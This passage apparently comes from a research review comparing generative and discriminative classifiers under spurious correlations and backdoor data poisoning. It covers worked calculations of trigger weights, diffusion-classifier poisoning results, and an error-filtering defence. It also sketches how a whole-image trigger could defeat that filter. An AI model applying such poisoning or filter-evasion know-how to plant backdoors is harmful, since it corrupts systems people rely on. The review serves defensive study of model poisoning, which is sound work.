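Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, dispute the general claim, arguing that comparing LDA with logistic regression mixes the effect of the training objective with that of the fitting procedure. LDA has an exact solution and an assumption that suits Gaussian data, whereas logistic regression's weights must be found iteratively. They compared two small neural networks with about 17,000 and 18,000 parameters, one discriminative and one generative, on similar synthetic data. The discriminative network did better overall and on the worst group at every sample size.

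In that experiment, the generative network's accuracy fell nearly to chance as up to 64 noise features were added. Those features have the same distribution in both classes, so a well-fitted density model would ignore them. The failure therefore suggests that the network fit the data poorly, and it is weak evidence about generative classifiers that model their data well.

Their experiments on text are harder to dismiss. They rewrote film reviews so that most positive ones were in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English, but assigned the styles at random in the test set. When 90% of the training reviews followed the pattern, worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero for a label-first GPT-2, compared with about 27% for BERT, a discriminative encoder. The two models had similar overall accuracy, but they also differ in architecture and pretraining.

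On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues found the opposite of Li and colleagues' result, including when both classifiers used the same architecture. Their largest GPT-2 model trained from scratch reached 36.7% worst-group accuracy with the label first and 54.0% with the label last. Its overall accuracy with the label first was 90.0%, about ten points above that of Li and colleagues' generative model. The two label-first models may just balance missed toxic comments and false alarms differently. Comparing worst-group accuracy after adjusting thresholds to match overall accuracy would help to settle this.

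*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares an image classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, with OpenCLIP, which matches images to captions and uses the same text encoder. Changing the background's texture lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy on 20 kinds of object from 91.4% to 72.4%, and OpenCLIP's from 97.5% to 90.1%. In another test, the models chose between a correct caption and one that misnamed one object. When the misnamed object was a small one in a scene dominated by a large one, the diffusion classifier chose correctly 58.5% of the time and OpenCLIP 76.8%.

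Fathi and colleagues trace both weaknesses to the scoring rule. A diffusion classifier sums its error over the whole image, so large regions affect the score more than small ones, whether or not they are relevant. The diffusion classifier did better on one test because it less often attributed one object's colour or shape to another. The two models were pretrained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generative training.

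*CNS-Bench* (2025) avoids that problem with a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet. Added snow and cartoon styles lowered its accuracy by 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 points for a supervised vision transformer and 5 for one pretrained without labels. Modeling the whole input can evidently make a classifier more sensitive to irrelevant parts of it. The Waterbirds result is still impressive, but resistance to shortcuts depends on the data and the model even without an attacker.

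### How a trigger differs from a benchmark shortcut

Several authors treat triggers as shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as an adversarial feature that introduces a spurious correlation with the target label. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) builds a defence for text classifiers on the same idea, and cites findings that models learn backdoor associations more easily than the real task. But *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have taken this approach. Triggers do resemble shortcuts, but the training data differ in two ways that matter here.

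Benchmark shortcuts usually have counterexamples. For example, the Waterbirds training set contains 56 waterbirds on land (*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, 2025), which contradict the rule that a land background means a landbird. A trigger that occurs only in poisoned images has no counterexamples, because every training image that contains it has the target label. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023), triggers were so strongly associated with the target label that poisoned texts were outliers from ordinary word statistics.

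Shortcuts and backdoor triggers also differ in how much of the data they explain. A water background gives the right answer for most waterbirds, so a discriminative network can fit most of the Waterbirds dataset without learning much about birds. A trigger may appear in only a few percent of the training images, so the network has to learn the real features to fit the rest, which is why a backdoored model is accurate on clean inputs. Generative training helps on Waterbirds by making the model learn features that a discriminative model neglects, but a backdoored discriminative model has already learned the real features, and the trigger overrides them.

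| Training data | Images in which the feature predicts the label | Label when the feature and the real content disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Most | Follows the bird |
| Waterbirds-100 | All | They never disagree |
| Clean-label backdoor | Part of the target class | They never disagree |
| Relabelling backdoor | Part of the target class | Follows the trigger |

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) tests a defence against shortcuts on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples to the shortcut. This makes it closer to a backdoor than ordinary Waterbirds, but it still lacks the conflict that relabelling creates. When an attacker adds a trigger to an image of a dog and labels it "cat", the trigger predicts the training label but the dog's real features don't, so the image is a counterexample to the core features.

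A classifier also cannot identify a feature as illegitimate from the data alone. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, triggers are indistinguishable from features already present in it. For example, it describes tennis balls in ImageNet as a natural trigger that an attacker could exploit without poisoning any data.

### A blue patch on blond faces

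Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, came close to testing a backdoor. They trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA after adding a small blue patch to 90% of the blond faces and no others. In poisoning terms, this is a clean-label attack with a target-class share of 90%. They then tested the models on faces without patches, and again with the patch on every non-blond face and no blond ones.

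| Classifier | Patch on blond faces | No patches | Patch on other faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Generative, one model per class label | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |

The generative classifier relied on the patch as heavily as the discriminative one. The last column mixes patched faces with unpatched blond ones, so the attack success rate has to be inferred. The discriminative model's two lower figures are possible only if at least 86% of the test faces were not blond, which means both models must have classified at least 94% of the patched faces as blond.

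Yang and colleagues conclude that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning. The weak generative classifier limits the evidence, since it did worse on unpatched faces than always answering "not blond" would have. The target-class share is also very high, and modern diffusion models might behave differently. Still, the experiment contradicts the idea that modelling the whole image is enough to stop a classifier from relying on a small patch.

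Chroma-VAE uses a generative model in another way, by dividing a variational autoencoder's code for each image into two parts. Both parts help to reconstruct the image, but only one feeds a classifier during training, and the shortcut collects there because it is the most compact way to predict the label. A new classifier then learns from the other part alone. The method does not need counterexamples to the shortcut. On composite images in which a digit always matched the item of clothing beside it, worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 0.8% for a method that gives extra weight to misclassified training examples. A typical backdoor trigger would be harder to handle because it predicts the label for only a small share of the data. The first classifier would also need real features, which could end up in the discarded part along with the trigger.

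### A trigger in the Gaussian example

We can turn Li and colleagues' example into a backdoor example by replacing the spurious feature with a trigger that equals 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The calculations below assume unlimited data and equal numbers of examples with each label. The results are inferences from this simplified model, and real images are far more complicated.

In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears on a share q of the target class and nowhere else. LDA gives it the weight

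2 / (1 − q)

which is 4 if half the target class carries it. With σ = 0.15, a typical input from the other class has log-odds of about −89, so the trigger has practically no effect. With σ = 0.6, it raises the share of such inputs that LDA assigns to the target from 2% to 22%. Here a trigger does behave like a benchmark shortcut, and reliable core features protect LDA. They also help logistic regression, at least with a penalty on its weights, because it already predicts the labels of the poisoned examples confidently and they barely affect the fit. The clean-label method that first distorts images towards other classes removes this protection from both.

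Relabelling changes the result completely. Now a share q of the examples labelled as the target come from the other class and carry the trigger. Within the target label, the trigger always coincides with a core feature that points the wrong way, and LDA's covariance matrix records this. Its weights become

w(core) = 2/σ² and w(trigger) = 4/σ² + 2/(1 − q)

The core feature has the same weight as on clean data, so clean accuracy hardly changes. When the trigger is added to a typical input from the other class, the core feature contributes −2/σ² and the trigger +4/σ², so the input scores at least as high for the target class as a genuine member does. With q = 0.3, the attack success rate is almost 100% for σ = 0.15 and 99% for σ = 0.6.

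When the core feature is more reliable, LDA gives the trigger more weight, because the trigger has to outweigh that feature. With benchmark shortcuts, a more reliable core feature has the opposite effect. Logistic regression also learns the backdoor, because no example of the other label carries the trigger and nothing in the data limits the trigger's weight. The example therefore gives no reason to expect generative training to do better when the trigger is fixed and clearly visible and the poisoned images are relabelled.

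### Strong, weak and variable triggers

A trigger is weak if it is hard to distinguish from natural variation. Suppose the feature that carries the trigger also varies at random in every image. The table shows the attack success rate on LDA for relabelled images, with q = 0.3 and σ = 0.15. The last column shows the rate for a classifier that knows the exact probability of each poisoned label.

| Size of trigger, in standard deviations of natural variation | LDA | Exact probabilities |
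|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 45% | 65% |
| 1 | 6% | 24% |

At the smallest size, even without the trigger, LDA assigns 1% of the same inputs to the target and the exact classifier assigns 4%. LDA is less vulnerable to weak triggers here, whereas logistic regression should come close to the exact probabilities. But LDA's advantage comes from its false assumption that each label corresponds to one Gaussian cloud. A perfect generative model would not have this advantage, because it would also give the exact probabilities.

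A trigger that people cannot see can still be strong in this sense. If the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image vary independently, a fixed pattern that shifts each by a tenth of a standard deviation has a combined size of √3072/10, or about 5.5 standard deviations. Real pixels are correlated, so the true figure depends on the pattern. A diffusion classifier adds up errors across the image, so a faint pattern over the whole image could affect its output more than a bright patch in one corner. The patch could still decide the outcome, because only the difference in error between classes matters, and a patch that occurs under a single label may make that difference large.

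Some attacks use a different trigger for each image. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) includes this distinction in its classification of triggers. If the attacker rotates among k fixed patterns, LDA eventually gives each pattern as much weight as it would give a single trigger, but it learns each from only 1/k of the poisoned examples. If the attacker adds a pattern to half the poisoned images and subtracts it from the other half, the pattern cancels out of the class means. Neither LDA nor logistic regression can then use the pattern, although a deep generative or discriminative network might.

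Generative classifiers would most plausibly have an advantage against triggers that vary. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, a feature that takes many forms within a class has a low probability in each form, so it carries less weight in a generative classifier's decision. A discriminative network only needs to find what the forms have in common. The advantage would shrink if the generative model captured the variation well, because a model that had learned the whole family of triggers would recognise a new one from that family.

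## Why an exact model of poisoned data contains the backdoor

A generative or discriminative learner that models a backdoored training set perfectly also learns the backdoor, because relabelling the triggered images makes the attacker's label the most probable one for a triggered input. A generative classifier can therefore resist such a backdoor only through some inaccuracy: an imperfect fit, smoothed estimates, or an assumption that the poisoned data violate.

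### The target class as a mixture

Suppose a share q of the examples with the target label are triggered images from other classes. The inputs under that label then follow

p̃(x | target) = (1 − q) p(x | target) + q p(x | triggered)

where p(x | triggered) is the distribution of images from other classes after the attacker has added the trigger. The other classes keep their distributions, since the attacker only removes some of their images at random. Now take a triggered picture of a cat. If the trigger never occurs under another label, the picture has zero density in every class except the target, and Bayes' rule gives

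p̃(target | x) = p̃(x | target) p(target) / [p̃(x | target) p(target) + 0] = 1

for any q above zero. A perfect discriminative classifier would learn the same probability directly. With less poison, a learner needs more data to find the pattern, but the exact answer stays the same.

If the trigger also occurs naturally, an exact model's prediction depends on how many triggered images carry each label. Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to 450 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each of the nine other classes, and relabels them as the target class. If five correctly labelled cats also carry the trigger, the model assigns a triggered cat to the target class with probability 50/55, or 91%. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes an attack on an ImageNet classifier that uses hats as the trigger. For that attack to work on an exact model, the poisoned images of dogs in hats would have to outnumber the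 unpoisoned ones.

Real learners are not exact, and Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bounded how much this matters. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the whole training set and R the average gap between the model's probabilities and the exact ones on poisoned data. Then

error on clean inputs ≤ R / (1 − ρ) + overlap

error on triggered inputs ≤ R / ρ + overlap

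The overlap term is small when the trigger moves inputs well outside the range of the clean data. With ρ = 1% and R = 0.001, the bound is about 0.001 for clean inputs and 0.1 for triggered ones. A model can therefore fit the poisoned data closely overall and still be wrong on a fair number of triggered inputs, if most of its errors are on those inputs. The bounds apply to any way of estimating the probabilities, including applying Bayes' rule to class densities.

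They also tested the theory on 100 points from two Gaussian classes, 20% of them poisoned, using kernel smoothing, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby labels. Kernel smoothing is usually classed as discriminative, but with one bandwidth for both classes it gives exactly the same probabilities as Bayes' rule applied to kernel density estimates. The simulation is thus also a test of a simple generative classifier, and the backdoor worked on it. Longer triggers worked better, as did triggers at right angles to the line between the class means. (Wang and colleagues' separate theorem on "generative models" concerns models that produce an output for a given input, such as image generators, and not generative classifiers.)

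### Flipped labels and clean-label attacks

If random label flips are rare enough that the correct label remains the most common one at every input, an exact learner still ranks the true class first. A backdoor with 450 poisoned images corrupts only 0.9% of CIFAR-10's training labels, but every training image with the trigger has a false label, so an exact learner assigns the false label to triggered images even though the rest of the dataset is labeled correctly.

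Under a clean-label attack, an exact model of the poisoned data has no defined prediction for a cat image with the trigger. The trigger appears in training only on real images of the target class, which includes no cats, so a cat with the trigger has zero density under every label, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

| Poisoning | Test input | Density under its true class | Density under the wrong label | Exact prediction |
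|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, below the majority | Ordinary image | Higher | Lower | True class |
| Relabelling backdoor | Triggered image from another class | Zero | Above zero | Target |
| Clean-label backdoor | Triggered image from another class | Zero | Zero | Undefined |

In the clean-label case, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for a triggered cat, so the classifier's answer depends on how it extrapolates. Two models that both fit the training distribution exactly can disagree about every such image. Generative and discriminative training could therefore differ more here, but theory alone doesn't settle which kind benefits. Some clean-label methods first distort the target images towards other classes. This makes the model more likely to give triggered cats the target label, because it has trained on images with that label that combine cat-like features with the trigger.

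### A patch in naive Bayes

Naive Bayes shows how an inexact model can either block a backdoor or make it stronger. In the earlier example, the 450 relabelled images make up 8.3% of the target class, and no image labelled "cat" carries the trigger. Without smoothing, naive Bayes would estimate the trigger's probability under "cat" as zero and assign any triggered image to the target over "cat", whatever else the image contained. Smoothing with one imaginary example raises the estimate to about 1 in 5,000.

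Suppose that the rest of a particular cat picture favours "cat" by 20 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-odds, and each one multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) If the trigger is a single feature, it favours the target by

log(0.083 / 0.0002) ≈ 6 nats

The picture still favours "cat" by 14 nats, so the backdoor fails. More poison would not make it succeed, because the trigger would add only log 5,000, or 8.5 nats, even if every image in the target class carried it.

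If the trigger is a patch of nine pixels that always appear together, naive Bayes still treats them as nine independent pieces of evidence. It adds 6 nats for each, 54 in total, so the target class leads by 34 nats. Four pixels would have been enough to put the target ahead. The patch hardly affects clean accuracy, because its absence counts against the target by only 0.8 nats.

| How the model treats the trigger | Content | Trigger | Total in favour of the target |
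|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, independent of the content | −20 | +6 | −14 |
| Nine pixels, independent of the content and each other | −20 | +54 | +34 |
| Trigger and content modelled together | – | – | +4 |

The last row describes a model that records which content the trigger appears with. It compares 50 triggered cats under the target label with the one imaginary example under "cat", so the odds favour the target 50 to 1. The content no longer counts against the target, because the poisoned images have the same content. Naive Bayes does not model this link between trigger and content, which protects it from the single-feature trigger but not from the patch. For the same reason, clean-label and relabelling attacks have almost the same effect on it. If half the target class carried a clean-label trigger, a single-feature trigger would add 7.8 nats and fail, while a nine-pixel patch would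 add 70 nats and succeed.

### Logistic regression and the weight of the trigger

Logistic regression avoids such double counting. It learns all its weights jointly, so correlated features share the credit for a prediction (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*). But it has no fixed limit on how much a single feature can count.

Before the model has learned the trigger, it gives the poisoned cat picture's false label a probability of about two in a billion. Training on this picture therefore pushes the trigger's weight up with a nearly maximal gradient, and the other poisoned images do the same. As in the Gaussian example, no example pushes the weight down, so it keeps growing until it exceeds the evidence from the picture's content. The false label's probability reaches 50% when the weight is 20 nats and 99.3% when it is 25. Logistic regression thus learns the single-feature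 trigger that naive Bayes ignored.

A penalty on squared weights can limit the trigger's influence, but it limits larger triggers less. A single weight of 25 adds 312λ to the penalty, where λ is the penalty's strength. Nine pixels that share the 25 nats equally add only 35λ. A larger patch therefore helps the attacker against both classifiers, because naive Bayes double counts its evidence and logistic regression penalizes its weights less.

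A stronger trigger in training can weaken an attack. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the training trigger while keeping the test trigger fixed. They proved that in regularised logistic regression the weight along the trigger's direction peaks at a finite strength and then declines towards zero. With a very strong trigger, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, which then stop affecting training. Attack success peaked in the same way in experiments with a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the training set poisoned.

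This protects the model only if the attacker has to use a weaker trigger at test time, such as a small sticker on a real road sign. A trigger at the strength used in training still works, because the smaller weight already fits the poisoned examples. The effect does not favour discriminative training, because Flynn and colleagues also proved it for least squares, which gives the same direction as LDA.

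### Spare capacity

The trigger's weight can grow freely because clean images never contain that feature. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this observation into a general condition. They consider two classes that some classifier in the learner's family separates perfectly, and a relabelling backdoor attack whose trigger doesn't change an example's true class.

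They measure vulnerability by memorisation capacity, the number of separate sets of inputs, never produced by clean data, that classifiers in the family can label in any way while remaining correct on clean data. If the capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that triggers can produce, a backdoor attack exists. The number of poisoned examples it needs depends on the complexity of the family and the desired success rate, not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can be tiny. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

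For linear classifiers, the capacity can be easy to calculate. If the inputs have d features but clean data vary in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s, since each unused direction can carry a trigger. Images with 3,072 colour values that all lay in a 1,000-dimensional subspace would allow at least 2,072 backdoors at once. With enough unused directions, a random pattern works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like. Wang and colleagues proved that even an arbitrarily faint trigger is enough in a direction where clean data don't vary. But if the data fill a convex region and the boundary must pass through the origin, the capacity is zero, because any change to the boundary misclassifies some clean inputs.

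These results apply only partly to generative classifiers. A family of class densities defines a family of classifiers, which has a memorisation capacity like any other. But the existence proof assumes a learner that minimises training errors. A generative classifier maximises the likelihood of the inputs, and may leave capacity unused even when using it would remove errors. With the single-feature trigger, for example, a weight of 25 on that feature would have fitted the poisoned examples, but naive Bayes computed a weight of about 6 from the counts.

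Zero capacity limits generative classifiers because no classifier in the family can combine perfect clean accuracy with a perfect backdoor, however the learner chooses among them. But the guarantee is narrow, since it does not rule out a backdoor that causes one clean error in a million. In the earlier Gaussian example with a trigger ten standard deviations strong, the clean data have some density everywhere, so a linear classifier cannot respond to the trigger without changing a few clean predictions. LDA still learned the backdoor with a 100% success rate.

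The form of the model also affects how strong a trigger has to be. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared a linear classifier with one that adds a single squared feature. They trained both by least squares on two Gaussian classes, where the attacker had shifted and relabelled a share π of one class. The trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as

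π^(−1/2) for the linear model and π^(−1/4) for the quadratic one

when π is small. With a hundredth of the poison, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, and the quadratic model one about three times as strong. With class means and covariances taken from handwritten 3s and 8s, 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1 succeeded 15% of the time against the linear model and 97% against the quadratic one.

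The squared feature detects the trigger because the poisoned points lie far out in one direction, where the feature's value is large. In Seddik and Seddik's main analysis, this feature points in the best direction for the attacker, so the comparison makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. However, features trained by gradient descent also aligned closely with the trigger.

A generative classifier can learn the same kind of detector. If each class has its own covariance matrix instead of a shared one, the boundary is quadratic. The poisoned points increase the target class's variance along the trigger's direction, so the classifier assigns inputs far along that direction to the target class. LDA's resistance to weak triggers would then come from its linear boundary, and a more realistic generative model could lose that resistance.

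### How faithfully generative models copy poisoned data

Deep generative models have ample capacity, so they are most likely to miss a backdoor through an imperfect fit. A rough calculation with the numbers above shows why this is possible. Suppose a discriminative network ignores the trigger and gives each of the 450 poisoned images log-odds of 20 nats against its training label. Averaged over all 50,000 images, this adds 0.18 nats to the loss, a large increase for a network that fits everything else well.

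A generative model gains about 15 nats of log-likelihood on each triggered cat by treating these cats as a separate group inside the target class. Averaged over the dataset, the gain is only 0.14 nats per image, while a good density model of CIFAR images has a total loss of roughly 6,000 nats per image. A model can therefore come within a few thousandths of a percent of the best possible loss without learning to connect the trigger, the cats and the target label. It may still learn the connection in practice, since an identical patch in 450 images is an easy pattern to learn. Only experiments, such as those on diffusion classifiers in the next section, can show whether it does, because a good likelihood is not evidence either way.

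Experiments on image generators show that they do pick up associations planted by an attacker, though often in weakened form. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, altered how often two features occur together without altering how often each occurs. For two yes/no features, the attack changes the four joint probabilities as follows:

| | Second feature absent | Second feature present |
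|---|---|---|
| First feature absent | a + ε | b − ε |
| First feature present | c − ε | d + ε |

Every row and column keeps its total, so checking single-feature frequencies cannot reveal the change. The attacker needs no access to the training process and only has to replace images that have one of the features with images that have both or neither.

They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. The models were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to generate images that a second network misclassifies as real, and diffusion models. Automatic classifiers then detected the two features in the generated images. The table gives the average correlation between the features.

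| Features | Generator | Clean training | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Olive oil, eggs (food photographs) | GAN | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Vanilla, baking soda (food photographs) | GAN | 0.00 | 0.28 |

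The correlation rose in all six cases, while the frequency of each feature and the image quality stayed about the same. In a further test on the GAN, the effect grew with the share of the data the attacker controlled and became statistically significant above about 10%.

The generators did not copy the poisoned distribution exactly. In Mohus and colleagues' worked example, which uses cheekbones and sex, the attacker replaces 58% of the training images, raising the correlation between the two attributes from −0.25 to about 0.94. The correlation in the generated images was much weaker, especially for the diffusion model. Errors in the automatic classifiers may explain some of the gap, since models trained on clean data also produced weaker correlations than their training data.

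Attacks on the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image, which are continuous features, gave mixed results. One attack designed to strengthen the correlation between green and blue instead slightly weakened it in the diffusion model.

A backdoor is also an association, between a trigger and a class label, so these results make it likely that a deep generative classifier would learn one at least partly. The share of poisoned data is much larger here than in a typical backdoor attack, but the planted association is subtler than a fixed patch that always appears with the same label. Naive Bayes would be immune to associative poisoning within a class because it uses only the frequencies of individual features, which the poisoning doesn't change. LDA would still be affected because its covariance matrix includes how features vary together.

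## Diffusion classifiers trained on backdoored images

Diffusion classifiers learn backdoors, but less readily than discriminative networks when the attacker poisons few images. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion classifier and a discriminative network on the same backdoored data. With 1% of the images poisoned, the attack worked on 62% of triggered test images for the diffusion classifier and 99% for the discriminative network. With 5% poisoned, the difference almost disappeared.

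### A small square on CIFAR-10

The attack added a black and white square, a tenth the size of the image, to pictures from other classes and relabelled them "deer". The discriminative network was a ResNet-18. The diffusion classifier used EDM, a popular diffusion model design, and assigned each image the label that gave the lowest error when the model removed noise added to the image.

| Poisoning rate | Target-class share | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, diffusion | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, diffusion |
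|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.4% | 62.4% | 94.9% | 95.6% |
| 5% | 31% | 100% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 100% | 98.6% | 94.1% | 94.7% |

The diffusion classifier was slightly more accurate on clean images at every poisoning rate, so poor learning does not explain its lower ASR at 1%. The target-class shares are based on a poisoning rate measured only over images outside the target class, as in Pan and colleagues' description of the attack. Elsewhere they define the rate over the whole training set, which would make the shares 9%, 33% and 50%.

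An exact model of the poisoned data would give the attacker's label to practically every triggered image at all three rates, so the 62.4% must reflect an imperfect fit. At 1%, 450 of the 5,450 training images labelled "deer" carry the trigger, and only 50 of those show, say, a truck. At 10%, 4,500 of 9,500 carry it. In an exact model, this larger share would make a triggered truck 5.7 times as probable under "deer" as at 1%. That gain of 1.7 nats is small compared with the evidence the rest of a picture usually provides, so most of the rise in ASR probably comes from the network learning the trigger better from ten times as many examples. Adding clean deer images while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed would separate the effect of their share from that of their number.

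An attacker can overcome the diffusion classifier's resistance by poisoning 2,250 images instead of 450. But then nearly a third of the images labelled "deer" show something else, which anyone who looks through that class will notice. The resistance therefore helps an owner who inspects the data. It may help more at poisoning rates below 1%, where an attack on the ResNet might still succeed, but Pan and colleagues did not test rates that low.

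### What poisoned diffusion models generate

Images from poisoned diffusion models help explain why the backdoor is weaker at low poisoning rates. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on poisoned versions of two photograph collections, ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) and Caltech15 (15 classes of 200 images each). They generated 1,000 images for the target label, "garbage truck" or "binoculars", and used separate classifiers to check each image for the trigger and for the right content.

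| Dataset and poisoning rate | Training images with the target label that have the trigger | Generated: trigger, wrong content | Generated: trigger, right content | Generated: trigger, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | about 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | about 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | about 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | about 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

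The trigger was more common in the generated images than in the training images with the same label, which Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification. Part of this comes from guidance, a standard sampling technique that exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested label from other images. Guidance can exaggerate a trigger that occurs under only one label because it is so distinctive, and stronger guidance did produce more triggers, especially at high poisoning rates. The diffusion classifiers described earlier generate no images and use no guidance, so trigger amplification does not imply that they overestimate how common the trigger is.

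The generated images with both the trigger and the right content are more informative. No training image shows a real garbage truck with the trigger, so a model that matched the training data exactly would never generate one. The model has evidently learned that the target label often comes with the trigger, but it has not fully learned that the trigger comes only with the wrong content. At 1% poisoning, most of the generated images with the trigger had the right content, and images with the wrong content became common only from about 5%. Pan and colleagues call this change a phase transition.

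This pattern could explain the classification results. If a model treats trigger and content as separate, the content of a triggered truck still counts against "deer", as it did for naive Bayes, and sometimes outweighs the trigger. Once the model has learned that triggered "deer" can look like trucks, the content no longer helps the model reject that label. This explanation is an inference, because the generation results above come from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model and the classification results come from a different model on CIFAR-10.

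Duplicates in the training set help the attacker a little. When Pan and colleagues put the trigger on duplicated ImageNette images, the share of generated images with the trigger and the wrong content rose from 33.8% to 37.8% at a 5% poisoning rate, and from 54.0% to 54.5% at 10%.

### Discarding the largest errors

A diffusion classifier produces an error for every part of the image, and Pan and colleagues used this to build a defence. The training images labelled "truck" did not contain the square, so the model removes noise there badly when given that label, and the largest errors fall on the trigger. The defence discards a fixed percentage of the largest errors and compares the labels using the remaining errors.

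A made-up example shows how this can reverse a decision. Divide a triggered picture of a truck into 1,000 small areas, ten of which contain the trigger:

- Under "truck", the error is 0.100 in each ordinary area and 1.000 in each area with the trigger, so the average is 0.109.
- Under "deer", the error is 0.105 everywhere, so "deer" wins.
- After the filter discards the ten largest errors under each label, the averages are 0.100 for "truck" and 0.105 for "deer", so "truck" wins.

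The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 as the filter discards more. The strongest setting discards 10% of the errors.

| Poisoning rate | No filter | Weak filter | Medium filter | Strongest filter | Clean accuracy, no filter | Clean accuracy, strongest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.4% | 23.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 45.4% | 39.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 98.6% | 75.8% | 52.8% | 45.7% | 94.7% | 90.9% |

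Even the weak filter removed more than half of the successful attacks at 1% poisoning, and it lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. The strongest filter lowered it by between 3 and 4 points, presumably because large errors also occur where the image really contradicts a label. A defender of a real dataset cannot measure ASR without knowing the trigger, so they would have to choose the filter by how much clean accuracy they were willing to lose.

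Even with the filter, the attack succeeded on 39% of triggered images at 5% poisoning. If the square's side is a tenth of the image's, it covers only about 1% of the picture, so a filter that discards 10% of the errors should be able to remove it completely. The attack probably survives because the network uses the whole noisy image to predict the noise in any one place. When the trigger is present and the label is "deer", a network trained on many triggered trucks can also predict the noise on the truck well. In the example, the error under "deer" in the ordinary areas would then fall from 0.105 towards 0.100, and the two labels would be almost tied after filtering. This would also explain why the filter works less well at higher poisoning rates.

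The filter resembles the robust estimators that protected LDA from outliers, since both discard extreme values before averaging. But it works at test time and leaves the poisoned model unchanged. It also relies on the classifier being generative, because a ResNet does not produce an error for each part of the image. The ResNet in this comparison had no defence, so the results do not show that a filtered diffusion classifier would beat a defended discriminative one.

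### Triggers spread over the whole image

Pan and colleagues tested the filter only on the small square. A trigger that covers the whole image should be much harder to filter out. In the example above, the trigger adds a total error of 9 under "truck". If that error were spread evenly over all 1,000 areas, the error in each would rise from 0.100 to 0.109. After the filter discards the largest 10% of errors, the averages would be 0.109 for "truck" and 0.105 for "deer", and the backdoor would succeed. An attacker who knew about the filter could choose such a trigger.

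The attack would still require the diffusion model to learn the pattern. No one has directly tested this in a diffusion classifier, but experiments with generated images suggest that diffusion models learn some whole-image patterns very well. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 after adding faint stripes to every image of one class. They then trained an ordinary classifier on equal numbers of real images and images from this model. Adding the stripes to test images from other classes caused the classifier to assign the target label to 99.6% of them, so the diffusion model must have reproduced the stripes faithfully.

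Finer patterns are less reliable. In *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023) redrew every training image with a public diffusion model that had not trained on the poisoned data. They then trained a new classifier on the redrawn images, guided by a classifier trained on the originals. About half the images with the target label were poisoned. The table gives the ASR for two datasets, ImageNette and a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

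| Trigger | ImageNette, original | ImageNette, redrawn | 100 classes, original | 100 classes, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard in a corner | 99.9% | 1.1% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 96.9% | 3.1% | 91.1% | 4.0% |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image | 85.4% | 18.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% |

Redrawing removed the noise pattern almost as well as it removed the corner patch, but many redrawn images kept pink areas or flowers from the Hello Kitty picture, which could act as new triggers. An attacker trying to get past the error filter would therefore do better with stripes or a faint picture than with random noise. These results concern what a diffusion model reproduces, and a pattern it fails to redraw could still affect its errors as a classifier.

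### Missing controls and replications

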